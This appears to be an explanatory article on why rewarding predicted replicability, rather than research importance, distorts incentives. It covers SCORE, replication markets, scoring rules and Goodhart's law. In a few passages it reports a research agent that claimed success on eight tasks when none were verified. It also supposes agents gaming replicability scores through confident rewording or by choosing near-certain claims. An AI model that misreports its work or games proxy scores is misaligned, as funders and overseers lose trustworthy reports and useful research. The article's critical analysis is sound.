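# Rewarding predicted replicability instead of research importance: how the incentive goes wrong and whether importance scores repair it

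## What replicability, importance and Goodhart's law mean here

Predicted replicability is the forecast probability that a research claim would hold up if somebody tested it again with new data. The forecast can come from a panel of experts, traders in a prediction market or a computer model. Interest in such forecasts grew because replications are slow and expensive, and science produces far more claims than anyone retests. In 2019 a programme called SCORE, funded by the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, set out to learn whether people or machines could supply the forecasts at scale. *Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE)* (Alipourfard et al., 2021) described the aim as rapid indicators that would guide attention and resources for further checking. The New York Times (2026) reported that Adam Russell, the DARPA manager who had the idea, pictured a kind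 of credit score for science.

A predicted replicability score helps readers decide what to trust and what to check first. But once a funder pays researchers according to the score, or a developer uses it to train a research agent (an AI system that chooses, runs or writes up research), it becomes an incentive to produce claims that score well. Those may be safe, incremental claims instead of important ones.

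### Replication and its neighbours

The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) distinguishes several terms that researchers have long used loosely. Reproducibility is whether the same analysis of the same data gives the published number again. Robustness is whether a finding holds under other defensible analyses of the same data, and replicability is whether it holds when the same question is tested with independent data. The Center, a US nonprofit that coordinated much of SCORE, had itself used "reproducibility projects" as a name for projects that collected new data.

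SCORE analysts reran the original analysis on the original data for 143 papers and got the published result at least approximately for 74% of them and precisely for 54%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). To test robustness, at least five analysts reanalysed each of 100 papers using methods they chose themselves. Only 34% of these reanalyses were within a narrow band around the original effect, though 74% led to the same conclusion. Across the programme, these measures were only weakly related to one another and to replicability, so a good forecast of one is a poor guide to the rest.

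No study repeats another exactly, so replication needs a definition. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, count a study as a replication only if a consistent result would raise confidence in the original claim and an inconsistent one would lower it. They reject the common idea that replication means repeating a procedure. If researchers would blame a failure on the new setting rather than doubt the claim, the study tests how far the claim generalises and is not a replication. People can disagree about which of these a given study does. Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. Whether a replication today should use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country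 depends on what the original claim was about.

A claim can also replicate and still mislead. Validity concerns whether the interpretation of a result is right, and two studies that share a confound or a faulty measure can produce matching results that support the same wrong conclusion. Nosek and Errington mention two claims that could both be highly replicable: wealthier countries have more obese people than poorer ones, and people in wealthier countries live longer. Concluding from this pair that obesity lengthens life would misread the evidence, but someone forecasting replication would have no reason to give either claim a lower score.

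### Half the papers, or a quarter, or three quarters

Tyner and colleagues carried out the replication study at the centre of SCORE. They began with a random sample of 3,900 papers, stratified across 62 journals in the social and behavioural sciences and published from 2009 to 2018, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Selection was no longer random after that, because a replication went ahead only if a team with suitable expertise and resources came forward. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164, testing 274 separate claims of positive results. They put their plans through peer review, registered them before starting, and used the original materials where these were relevant and available. Their samples were large enough that the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original.

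Of the 274 claims, 151 (55.1%) replicated by the usual criterion, a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Some papers contributed several claims, and the rate is 49.3% when each paper counts once. About 40% of papers showed no significant effect in the replication, and about 10% showed a significant effect with the opposite pattern. The median effect size fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on the correlation scale, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Some of that decline follows from the design, because the project retested only positive results, and results that were partly due to chance tend to be weaker when retested.

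The 49.3% figure comes from one of the 13 criteria that Tyner and colleagues applied. Across all 13, the share of papers that replicated ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate came from testing whether the effect was significant when the original and new evidence were pooled. This test is generous because it includes the original result, which was selected for being positive. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original effect fell inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the new data.

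A claim with the study's median figures shows how the criteria can disagree. Suppose the original study found a correlation of 0.25 in 206 observations and the replication found 0.10 in 545. The standard error of the new estimate is about 0.043, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. The claim replicates by the significance criterion because that interval excludes zero, but fails by the interval criterion because it also excludes 0.25. Pooling the two studies gives a correlation of about 0.14, well above zero, which again counts as a success.

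Anyone who builds a forecaster of replication therefore has to choose which criterion of success it predicts. The choice matters because the criteria agree only moderately, with a median correlation of 0.51 between the verdicts of any two. Each criterion can also be gamed in its own way. For example, if success meant that the replication's estimate fell inside the original study's interval, a small original study with a wide interval would pass more easily than a large, precise one.

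### Research importance

Research importance is how much a result, if true, would change what other people know or can do. The "if true" keeps importance separate from the probability that the result is true. In 1953, the geochemist Clair Patterson calculated that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, 1.2 billion years older than earlier estimates. Critics tried to disprove the result and failed, according to The New York Times, but the claim was just as important before they tried.

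Nobody can judge a result's importance on the day it is published. Importance depends largely on what others go on to do with the result, and partly on whether the claim is true, which can stay unsettled for a very long time. In 1976, archaeologists discovered a hunting camp at Monte Verde in Chile, which they dated to about 14,500 years ago, much older than any previous evidence of people in the Americas. No independent team repeated the work for almost 50 years. In March 2026, a team that had done so dated the occupation to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original team disputes the new dates, so a funder who had rewarded the discovery for its importance would still not know whether the money was well spent.

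Early replications can also mislead. Otto Loewi's experiment on frog hearts, which indicated that nerves signal by releasing a chemical, contributed to a Nobel Prize in 1936. Loewi and others later failed to replicate it. Nosek and Errington explain that the original experiment used winter frogs, and that frog hearts respond far less to the chemical in summer. A panel that scored the claim on those failures would have given a lower score to one of the more consequential results in physiology.

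The result of a replication can at least be judged by a stated rule. Importance has no equivalent test, so a reward given within a grant cycle or a training run has to use an importance score, such as a citation count, a forecast of citations or a rating by experts. The same practical pressure led SCORE to focus on replicability. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, said in an interview with Brown (2026), *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust*, that replicability is only one part of credibility and that the programme started with it to narrow the problem.

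### Goodhart's law

Predicted replicability is thus a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of what somebody wants. The forecast stands in for a replication, the replication for the truth of the claim, and the truth of the claim for its contribution to knowledge. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once people or systems optimise for it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The best-known wording is now "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

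Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens, and Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) gives simple models of them.

In regressional Goodhart, the proxy M is the goal G plus noise e, so selecting for high M selects for high e as well as high G. If G and e are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a claim with M = 2 has an expected G of 1. A journal that selects papers for striking effects therefore also selects for samples that exaggerate the effect by chance.

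Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relation that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Among typical papers, higher predicted replicability may well go with more careful work, but the claims that score 99% may mostly be ones that everybody already believed.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal. In SCORE, 77% of papers with shared data and code reproduced precisely, compared with 11% of papers whose datasets analysts had to rebuild from public sources. If part of that gap exists because careful researchers are more likely to share, a rule that makes careless researchers share too will improve reproducibility by less than the gap suggests.

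Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. Researchers who discover which phrases raise a forecasting model's predictions can add those phrases to the abstract without changing the study. The EA Forum's entry on Goodhart's law gives an older academic example, in which a university promotes people based on their number of papers and they respond by splitting one paper into three.

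*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the regressional form belongs on the list. It suggests that this form is merely the error in any imperfect proxy, whereas Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. The objection has some merit, since Garrabrant's own advice for the purely regressional case is to keep choosing the option with the highest proxy value but expect its true value to be lower. A funder facing only this form could keep using the score and discount it. Under the other forms, a higher score can be uninformative or even indicate a lower true value.

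El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the proxy too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it harms the goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the gap between proxy and goal, particularly on how often that gap is very large. Under the weak law, rewarding replicability would make the literature more reliable but no more important, while under the strong law it would draw effort away from important questions.

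### A safe claim against a large one

Suppose a researcher can spend next year on one of two studies. The first tests an effect that twenty laboratories have already found, this time in a slightly older age group, and has a predicted replicability of 95%. The second makes a claim that would overturn the accepted explanation in its field, and has a predicted replicability of 20%. If researchers are paid in proportion to predicted replicability, the first study earns almost five times as much, regardless of how much the field would learn from either. Anyone proposing such a reward needs to establish whether real rewards would influence researchers' choices this strongly, and whether adding an importance score would correct the problem or only give researchers something else to game.

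Research agents make the shortage of checking more pressing. Scientists already publish more than 10 million studies and other items a year, according to The New York Times, while SCORE's teams needed about four years to replicate findings from 164 papers. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that automated methods often produce claims faster than anyone can independently examine them. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) calls the distance between output and checking the "verification gap" and extrapolates that it could grow by a factor of 250 to 30,000 within five years. That estimate deserves little weight because it is based on how quickly the length of tasks agents can complete doubles, not on a count of claims, and it assumes that human checking capacity stays constant.

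Agents may take over some of the checking as well. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* describes a benchmark in which agents try to replicate claims, including some that do not hold up. So far, though, checking has lagged behind production. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports a test in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but verification confirmed none. The problem also varies by field. A machine can check a proof, as *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) points out, but in the physical sciences only measurement can settle whether a result matches the world.

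For empirical claims, a forecast is a tempting substitute for measuring replicability, and people in SCORE forecast replication outcomes correctly about three times in four. An agent in training could generate thousands of candidate claims and keep the ones with the highest scores. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that Goodhart effects matter more the harder a proxy is optimised, so a flaw in the score that a human researcher might never notice could shape most of what the agent produces.

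## How a predicted-replicability score is made and paid out

A predicted-replicability score applies to a single claim, so someone first has to decide what a paper claims. In SCORE, the Center for Open Science did this by picking out main findings and the statistics behind them. One example in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) is the finding that people who perceived more conflict between their goals felt more pressed for time. Forecasters receive that claim with an effect size and a p-value of .006 (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect). They then estimate whether the same result would turn up in new data. They are not asked whether it would change how anyone in the field thinks about time pressure.

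The next step is to collect forecasts. In one of SCORE's two human forecasting projects, described in *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020), each round began with a week of surveys, in which people gave their own probabilities, followed by two weeks of trading in a replication market. This is a prediction market whose contracts pay according to the outcome of a replication. A typical contract pays $1 if the claim replicates and nothing if it doesn't. If the contract costs 55 cents, someone who gives the claim a 70% chance of replicating expects to gain 15 cents by buying it, and the purchase pushes the price up. When trading closes, the organisers treat the final price as the crowd's probability that the claim will replicate.

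The first round covered 300 claims and attracted 218 active traders, who made 1,729 trades. That is thin trading, at fewer than six trades per claim. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) ran markets on a much smaller set of psychology studies in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, and each claim in their first round attracted 95 trades on average.

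SCORE's other human project, repliCATS, used discussion instead of trading. Participants judged a claim, discussed it in a group and judged it again. The organisers then combined the judgements with a formula. The dataset *repliCATS-SCORE* covers 4,000 claims assessed this way.

A trained model can forecast replication without a crowd. Its developers take claims with known replication results, record features of each original study, and fit a model that uses those features to estimate the probability that the claim will replicate. Scoring another claim then takes almost no effort, so a developer training a research agent would most likely use this version.

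### The Brier score

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because they do best under it by reporting the probability they actually believe. Replication forecasts are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the claim replicates, 0 if it fails), so lower scores are better.

A forecaster who believes a claim has a 70% chance of replicating and reports 0.7 will score 0.09 if it replicates and 0.49 if it fails, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 0.9 gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. Hedging at 0.5 gives 0.25 whether or not the claim replicates. If the true belief is q and the report is r, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (r − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when r equals q.

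Always reporting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, which is the standard benchmark because it requires no knowledge of the claims. A forecaster can beat it through calibration (claims given 30% replicate about 30% of the time) and discrimination (claims that replicate get higher forecasts than claims that don't). Calibration alone is of little use to a funder. If half of all claims replicate, a forecaster who always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which claims are more likely to replicate.

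### Forecasts that nobody will check

A forecast can't be scored without an outcome, and most claims are never tested. Liu and colleagues expected about 100 replications with newly collected data and 150 with existing datasets, for a pool of 3,000 publications. In an ordinary market, traders would concentrate on the claims they expected to be tested and neglect the rest. This problem would be worse if low prices triggered replications, because traders could then manipulate prices to force tests of the claims on which they stood to win most.

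Replication Markets used a decision market, which combines a prediction market for each claim with a random draw that decides which claims to test. If a claim has probability p of being drawn, the organisers multiply its payoffs by 1/p when it is drawn, and contracts on undrawn claims pay nothing. With p at 5%, a contract that would ordinarily pay $1 pays $20, so if the claim is certain to replicate, the trader's expected payment is 0.05 × $20 = $1. With p at 50%, the contract pays $2 and the expected payment is still $1. Traders therefore have the same incentive to be accurate about every claim that has some chance of being drawn, and the organisers can make doubtful claims more likely to be drawn without weakening that incentive.

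This works only if the organisers know p, the chance that a study is tested. Because SCORE relied on teams volunteering, that chance depended on how easy the study was to repeat, which an experienced trader could guess. The scheme also replaces modest, regular payments with rare, large ones, which will put some people off.

Even for the claims that are drawn, results take about a year, a long time to wait for a prize. For the surveys, Liu and colleagues therefore used a surrogate scoring rule, which scores a forecast against a stand-in for the outcome and corrects for the stand-in's errors. Let e0 be the chance that the stand-in is "replicates" when the claim would really fail, and e1 the chance that it is "fails" when the claim would really replicate. Write S(r, 1) for the Brier score of forecast r if the claim replicates and S(r, 0) for its score if the claim fails. The forecaster then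 receives:

- if the stand-in is "replicates", [(1 − e0) × S(r, 1) − e1 × S(r, 0)] / (1 − e0 − e1)
- if the stand-in is "fails", [(1 − e1) × S(r, 0) − e0 × S(r, 1)] / (1 − e0 − e1)

Suppose e0 is 0.2, e1 is 0.3 and the forecast is 0.7, so the Brier score is 0.09 if the claim replicates and 0.49 if it fails, as before. The formulas give −0.15 when the stand-in is "replicates" and 0.65 when it is "fails". If the claim would replicate, the forecaster gets −0.15 with probability 0.7 and 0.65 with probability 0.3, which averages 0.09. If it would fail, the average is 0.2 × (−0.15) + 0.8 × 0.65 = 0.49. Both averages match the true Brier scores, although nobody has run a replication.

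The organisers estimate the stand-in and its error rates from participants' own predictions across many claims, under assumptions about how forecasters err. If nearly everyone made the same mistake, the stand-in would contain it too. Liu and colleagues found that survey forecasts weighted in this way correlated strongly with market prices, but some people took part in both the survey and the market, so both could have been wrong in the same way.

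The surrogate scores let Replication Markets award prizes every month, and participation rose. But paying only the top performers slightly weakens the guarantee of honesty, because a forecaster who has to finish near the top may do better with a bold forecast than an honest one.

### The forecaster's incentive and the author's

A proper scoring rule pays forecasters for accuracy, so a forecaster who correctly gives a claim a 10% chance of replicating earns as much as one who correctly gives another claim 90%. But an author whose reward depends on the level of the score earns far more for a safe claim than for a bold one. Even if the forecasters are honest, the author still has an incentive to make claims that they expect to replicate.

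This incentive gets stronger as forecasters get better at separating likely claims from unlikely ones, because the author then loses more by making an unlikely one. If forecasters knew nothing and reported 0.5 for everything, the author would earn the same for any claim and could choose a project on other grounds.

Liu and colleagues wrote that, besides helping readers and guiding replication effort, the assessments could serve as "an incentive to motivate authors to better ensure their replicability". That is a reasonable hope if the author's question is fixed. Someone committed to testing whether conflicting goals make people feel rushed can raise the score by recruiting more participants or measuring time pressure more carefully, both of which improve the study. But authors also choose their questions, and swapping a risky question for a safe one is often much cheaper than quadrupling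 a sample.

The same paper suggests that AI conferences, overwhelmed with submissions, could use quick replication forecasts to reject some papers early. It adds that the markets would then need decision-market scoring to prevent improper incentives. This scoring stops traders from manipulating prices to affect which papers get tested, but it doesn't stop authors from dropping an improbable claim and writing a different paper because they expect early rejection.

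*Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) describes a gentler use of the score. An editor could require authors to replicate their own result if its predicted chance of replicating was below 0.7. By the paper's estimate, only about 10% of results that don't replicate would avoid this requirement. The rule still creates extra work for authors who make improbable claims, but it lets them prove the forecast wrong.

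A research agent that both writes claims and forecasts them could improve its score by choosing claims whose outcome is almost certain. An honest forecaster who gives a claim probability q has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), which is 0.25 at 50% and under 0.05 at 95%, and lower scores are better. Even a proper scoring rule would therefore push the agent towards claims that hardly need testing. A forecasting competition avoids this problem by giving everyone the same claims.

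### How accurate the forecasts are

People predict replicability moderately well. In *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, Mody and colleagues report the accuracy of SCORE's two human projects. The median was 73% for Replication Markets (range 68% to 76%) and 68% for repliCATS (59% to 78%). The Center for Open Science gives the top of each range, 76% and 78%, as the projects' success rates on the best-performing metric. Both projects forecast claims from 3,000 papers, but the check used only 37 replications, so 76% and 78% are one claim apart. Both projects had a median AUC of 0.76, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that didn't.

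These results are close to those of earlier markets, which predicted 73% of 104 replications correctly. Traders tend to be too optimistic. In the 28 replications that Chandrashekar and colleagues studied, market prices implied that 70% would succeed, but only 57% did. Prices had a correlation of 0.43 with the outcomes, compared with 0.26 for average survey answers. If traders were equally overoptimistic about every claim, this wouldn't change which of two claims earned more, but more claims could pass an editor's fixed threshold. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) found the same optimism across 70 studies, and that an estimate calculated from the published statistics was a cheap alternative to running a market.

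Machine forecasts have been less consistent. Altmejd and colleagues trained a model on 131 replications of experiments in psychology and economics. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with 57% for predicting that every study would fail to replicate. They also registered forecasts for 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science* before anyone had replicated them, and got 71% right. They point out that even a perfect model could not reach 100%, because a replication with 90% power misses a real effect one time in ten. Yang and colleagues reported in 2020 that a study's text and statistics together predicted replication about as well.

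SCORE's machine results were worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three systems: MACROSCORE, A+ and Synthetic Markets, in which bots trade with one another. The developers designed them to predict human experts' assessments because they had only a limited set of replication outcomes. The systems matched the spread of human judgements modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't. This may be partly because they imitated forecasters who are themselves wrong a quarter of the time. The earlier successes also came from lab experiments in two disciplines, whereas SCORE's claims ranged from criminology to marketing.

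A related experiment shows this kind of failure. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) trained trading bots on 402 past replications, using 41 features of each claim, and tested them on 30 claims from SCORE. The bots' final prices all fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so they predicted that every claim would replicate, but only 17 did. The average price was 0.67 for those 17 and 0.66 for the 13 that failed. The Brier score works out at 0.249, practically the same as reporting 0.5 for every claim. When human researchers traded alongside the bots, the average error fell in four of six fields, but the combined market predicted only 16 of the 30 outcomes correctly.

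The best recent evidence on how well machines predict replicability comes from the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a public competition that the Center for Open Science launched in 2025. Teams could use any automated method, including language models, and trained their methods on hundreds of known replication outcomes.

| Round | Teams | Claims | Share that replicated | Teams beating 0.25 | Replication rate, top-rated fifth v bottom-rated fifth |
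|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 52% | 0 | 4 points apart |
| 2 | 15 | 130 | 55% | 15 | 78% v 33% |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 46% | 8 | 61% v 29% |

After Round 1, the organisers released its outcomes as training data, and forecasts improved in Round 2. Median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66 and median accuracy from 51% to 63%, according to the preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, which reports that the top models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims. Round 3 was harder. The Center for Open Science suggests that teams had become used to a replication rate about ten points higher than Round 3's. The Round 3 claims also came from a replication project on health behaviour instead of SCORE, and there were only 41 of them. The comparisons in the table use each team's best set of forecasts, chosen after the results were known, so they somewhat overstate the teams' performance.

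The Center for Open Science has said that models would need to score below 0.20 consistently before automated prediction could be a viable way to address the shortage of evaluation. It promised a fuller analysis of the competition for autumn 2026, but the analysis had apparently not appeared by early December.

In Round 2, a third of the claims in the bottom-rated fifth replicated, so a funder who rejected that fifth would have thrown out many sound claims. The claims with the very highest scores replicated less often than forecast in both Round 2 and Round 3. An agent trained to produce top-scoring claims would therefore be working in the range where scores were too high.

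### What raises a score

In the model that Altmejd and colleagues built, the most useful features were the original study's p-value, effect size and statistical power, which carry much the same information. Suppose a study's estimate is exactly right and somebody repeats the study with the same number of people. The repeat will reach significance half the time if the original p-value was .05, about 80% of the time if it was .005, and about 91% of the time if it was .001. Published estimates are usually too large, so the real chances are lower, but a smaller p-value still suggests a better chance of replicating. Large samples and large effects both produce small p-values.

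The type of claim also affects the score. A main effect is a claim such as "reminders increase saving", while an interaction is one such as "reminders increase saving more among the young". In the data that Altmejd and colleagues used, 8 of 41 interactions replicated, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. They note that some of this gap may be spurious, because interactions need larger samples and the replications may have been too small to detect them. A model trained on the data will still give interactions lower scores, including those that would show who benefits from a treatment.

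A paper's wording also helps predict whether it will replicate. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, 2024) analysed 299 studies with published replications. Replicable studies tended to have detailed, complex and confident prose, while non-replicable ones tended to be vaguer, more positive and more persuasive in tone. Adding the text to a model that already used facts about the paper, its authors and its statistics raised the AUC slightly, from 0.70 to about 0.72. The text-based predictions also tracked expert traders' prices more closely than those without the text, so the traders may have been responding to some of the same cues.

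A claim scores well on these features when the effect is simple, large and precisely measured, and the paper describes it confidently and in detail. Shorter papers also score better. Such a claim could be important, but none of these features measures how much anyone would learn from it.

Altmejd and colleagues warned that using their model would change how scientists design studies. They welcomed some of the likely changes, such as larger samples for anyone determined to find an interaction. Other changes would only make the model less accurate. If everyone shortened their papers without improving the science, for example, length would stop predicting replication. Text-based scores seem especially vulnerable to this. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* (Mottelson and Kontogiorgos, 2023) re-examined a model that had scored more than 14,000 psychology papers from their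 text, and found that its predictions were correlated with language style, which does not cause a finding to replicate. A research agent can rewrite a vague paragraph in confident detail far more easily than it can pay to double a sample.

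## Why likely claims score higher than informative ones

A paper's predicted replicability depends on its statistics and wording, but also on how likely the claim was to be true before anyone ran the study, which careful work can't change. Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, mention a search for ways that bodily actions influence people, which might find that cranking a handle clockwise rather than anticlockwise makes them more open to new experiences. Researchers who look for surprises like this mostly test false ideas, some of which pass the test by luck.

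### How the prior affects the score

Take 1,000 claims with a prior probability of 0.09, the value that Lewandowsky and Oberauer use for psychology. About 90 of them are true and 910 are false. Suppose each claim gets one study with a power of 0.8, so a true claim has an 80% chance of a significant result. With the usual threshold of 0.05, a false claim has a 5% chance. The studies will produce about 72 true positives and 46 false ones, so the share of positive results that are true, the positive predictive value (PPV), is about 61%. For any prior p,

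PPV = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.05(1 − p))

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, used a version of this formula to argue that false findings outnumber true ones in many fields. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, restates it in terms of odds. A positive result multiplies the odds that any claim is true by 0.8/0.05 = 16. Odds of 1 to 1 become 16 to 1, while odds of 1 to 10 become only 16 to 10.

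A positive result can then replicate in two ways. If the claim is true, a new study with the same power succeeds 80% of the time. If the claim is false, the new study is significant 5% of the time, but half of those results point in the wrong direction and don't count, which leaves 2.5%. So

chance of replication = PPV × 0.8 + (1 − PPV) × 0.025

Pollanen derives the same formula with 0.05 in the last term, which ignores direction. For the claims with a prior of 0.09, the chance of replication is 0.613 × 0.8 + 0.387 × 0.025 = 0.50. A perfectly informed and honest forecaster would give these claims that score even if every study behind them was flawless.

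### How much the study teaches

Information gain is the amount by which a study can be expected to reduce uncertainty about whether a claim is true. The uncertainty about a claim with probability x, measured in bits, is

h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

This is 1 bit when x is 0.5 and falls to zero as x approaches 0 or 1. A study gives a significant result with probability s = 0.8p + 0.05(1 − p), after which the claim has probability PPV. Otherwise the result is not significant, and the claim has probability n = 0.2p / (1 − s). The information gain is the uncertainty before the study minus the average uncertainty after it:

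information gain = h(p) − [s × h(PPV) + (1 − s) × h(n)]

For a claim with even odds, h(p) is 1 bit. A significant result has probability 0.425 and leaves 0.323 bits of uncertainty, while a nonsignificant result has probability 0.575 and leaves 0.667 bits. The gain is 1 − (0.425 × 0.323 + 0.575 × 0.667) = 0.48 bits.

| Prior probability | Probability after a positive result (PPV) | Probability after a negative result | Chance that a positive result replicates | Information gain from the first study |
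|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 61% | 2% | 0.50 | 0.20 bits |
| 0.50 | 94% | 17% | 0.75 | 0.48 bits |
| 0.90 | 99.3% | 65% | 0.79 | 0.17 bits |
| 0.98 | 99.9% | 91% | 0.80 | 0.04 bits |

As the prior rises from 0.09 to 0.5, the chance of replication rises by 25 percentage points and the information gain more than doubles. The gain peaks at a prior of about 0.47. Between 0.5 and 0.98, the chance of replication rises by less than 5 points while the information gain falls by 92%. A claim with a prior of 0.98 has only 0.14 bits of uncertainty to remove, so even a perfect study could add little information.

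Studying the 9% claim is slightly more informative than studying the 90% claim, yet a positive result scores 0.50 for the 9% claim and 0.79 for the 90% claim. More powerful replications don't change this pattern. With 99% power, the scores for the four priors are 0.62, 0.93, 0.98 and 0.99.

Judging by the table, the best option is to test claims with roughly even odds of being true. These are the most informative to test, and their positive results still replicate three times in four. *The world of research has gone berserk* (2018) leaves this option out when it presents a choice between exciting studies that are probably false and reliable ones that add little to knowledge.

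### When the pressure helps and when it harms

Whether a reward for predicted replicability does good therefore depends on how high a score it requires. Altmejd and colleagues suggested a cutoff of 0.7 for editors. In this model, a positive result reaches 0.7 if the claim's prior was at least 0.30. An author who had been testing long shots could respond by choosing claims with a prior of 0.30 or 0.40, and readers would learn more from each study. If an editor raised the cutoff to 0.79, the prior would have to be at least 0.83, and most of the claims worth testing would no longer qualify.

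If the reward is proportional to the score, researchers have little incentive to choose likelier claims when scores are already high. A positive result for a claim that was 98% likely to be true before the study earns only about 6% more than one for a claim that was 50% likely, which might not persuade anyone to give up an interesting question. Two common features of reward schemes make this incentive much stronger.

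Rewarding only positive results favors likely claims. A study of the claim with a 50% chance of being true has a 42.5% chance of producing a positive result, and that result has a 75.4% chance of replicating, so the expected reward per study is 0.32. For the 98% claim, the chances are 78.5% and 79.9%, and the expected reward is 0.63, almost twice as much. For the 9% claim, it is 0.06. Researchers choosing what to study will care more about these expected rewards than about the scores of finished papers.

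The other is competition by rank. If a research agent generates thousands of candidate claims and keeps the top 1%, only the order of their scores matters, not the size of the differences. A claim that scores 0.799 beats one that scores 0.795 as surely as it beats one that scores 0.50. With an accurate forecaster, the agent would end up with claims that hardly anyone doubted.

The reward also gives researchers who make safe claims little reason to be careful. Ioannidis adds a bias term to the formula, defined as the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive. If that share is 10%, the replication chance of a positive result falls from 0.50 to 0.30 for the 9% claim. It stays at 0.80 for the 98% claim, because almost any positive result for that claim will be right, however the researchers got it. A funder using this reward would therefore pay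 as much for sloppy work as for careful work when the conclusion was widely expected.

Researchers who test long shots can honestly raise their scores by demanding stronger evidence. Suppose they use a threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05 in the original study and keep power at 0.8. For a claim with a 9% prior probability, the PPV then rises from 61% to 94%, and the chance of replication rises from 0.50 to 0.75, the same as for a 50% claim at the ordinary threshold. The study also yields more information, 0.28 bits instead of 0.20, but needs about 70% more participants. If they enlarge the sample but leave the threshold at 0.05, the PPV can never exceed 66%, because false claims still pass at the same rate. Pollanen calls this the fixed-α ceiling and notes that it applies to significance verdicts, not to readers who consider the strength of the evidence.

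### When true effects vary in size

The calculation so far treats claims as either true or false and gives every true claim the same power. Wilson, Harris and Wixted (2020), in *Science is not a signal detection problem*, argue that this is at best a useful fiction. Hardly any effect is exactly zero, and effects range from negligible to large, so the important fact about a claim is its effect size.

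Wilson and colleagues apply this view to a 2015 project that repeated psychology experiments, in which only 36% of 97 significant findings were significant again. If all the findings that failed to replicate had been false, their effects in the replications should have averaged zero, but the average was significantly above zero. Simulations with continuous effect sizes suggested that about 70% of the overall drop in effect size came from regression to the mean, the tendency for results selected because they are large to be smaller when repeated. Other plausible assumptions gave 40% to 50%. Wilson and colleagues conclude that most of the original findings were exaggerated but true, in the sense that the effect had the right direction.

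This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a mixture of some real effects and many null ones would also average above zero. The simulations also assume that no effect is exactly zero, so a finding in them can be false only if it has the wrong sign. Such findings made up about 3.5% of the significant results in the social psychology simulation.

Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, responded to this criticism with simulations. They let effects vary continuously but counted a claim as true only if its effect was larger than half a standard deviation. The PPV still fell as true effects became rarer under every distribution of effects they tried. For a well-powered trial with even prior odds and little bias, the PPV was 85% in the true-or-false model and 76% when effects followed a single bell curve centered on zero.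 For a well-powered exploratory study with a prior of about 9% and more bias, the figures were 20% and 17%, respectively. Continuous effects lowered the PPV slightly because many effects fell just below the cutoff and still came out significant.

The two teams disagree mainly about what "true" means. Wilson and colleagues would call a tiny effect in the right direction true, while Neves and colleagues would call it false. The usual criterion for replication fits Wilson and colleagues' definition, since it requires a significant result in the right direction but no minimum effect size. Researchers can therefore also score well with an uninformative claim by testing a tiny effect in a large sample. An effect of 0.05 standard deviations, studied in 10,000 people, will be significant in more than 99% of replications with the same sample size. An effect ten times as large, studied in 25 people,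 will be significant in about two thirds of replications with 25 people.

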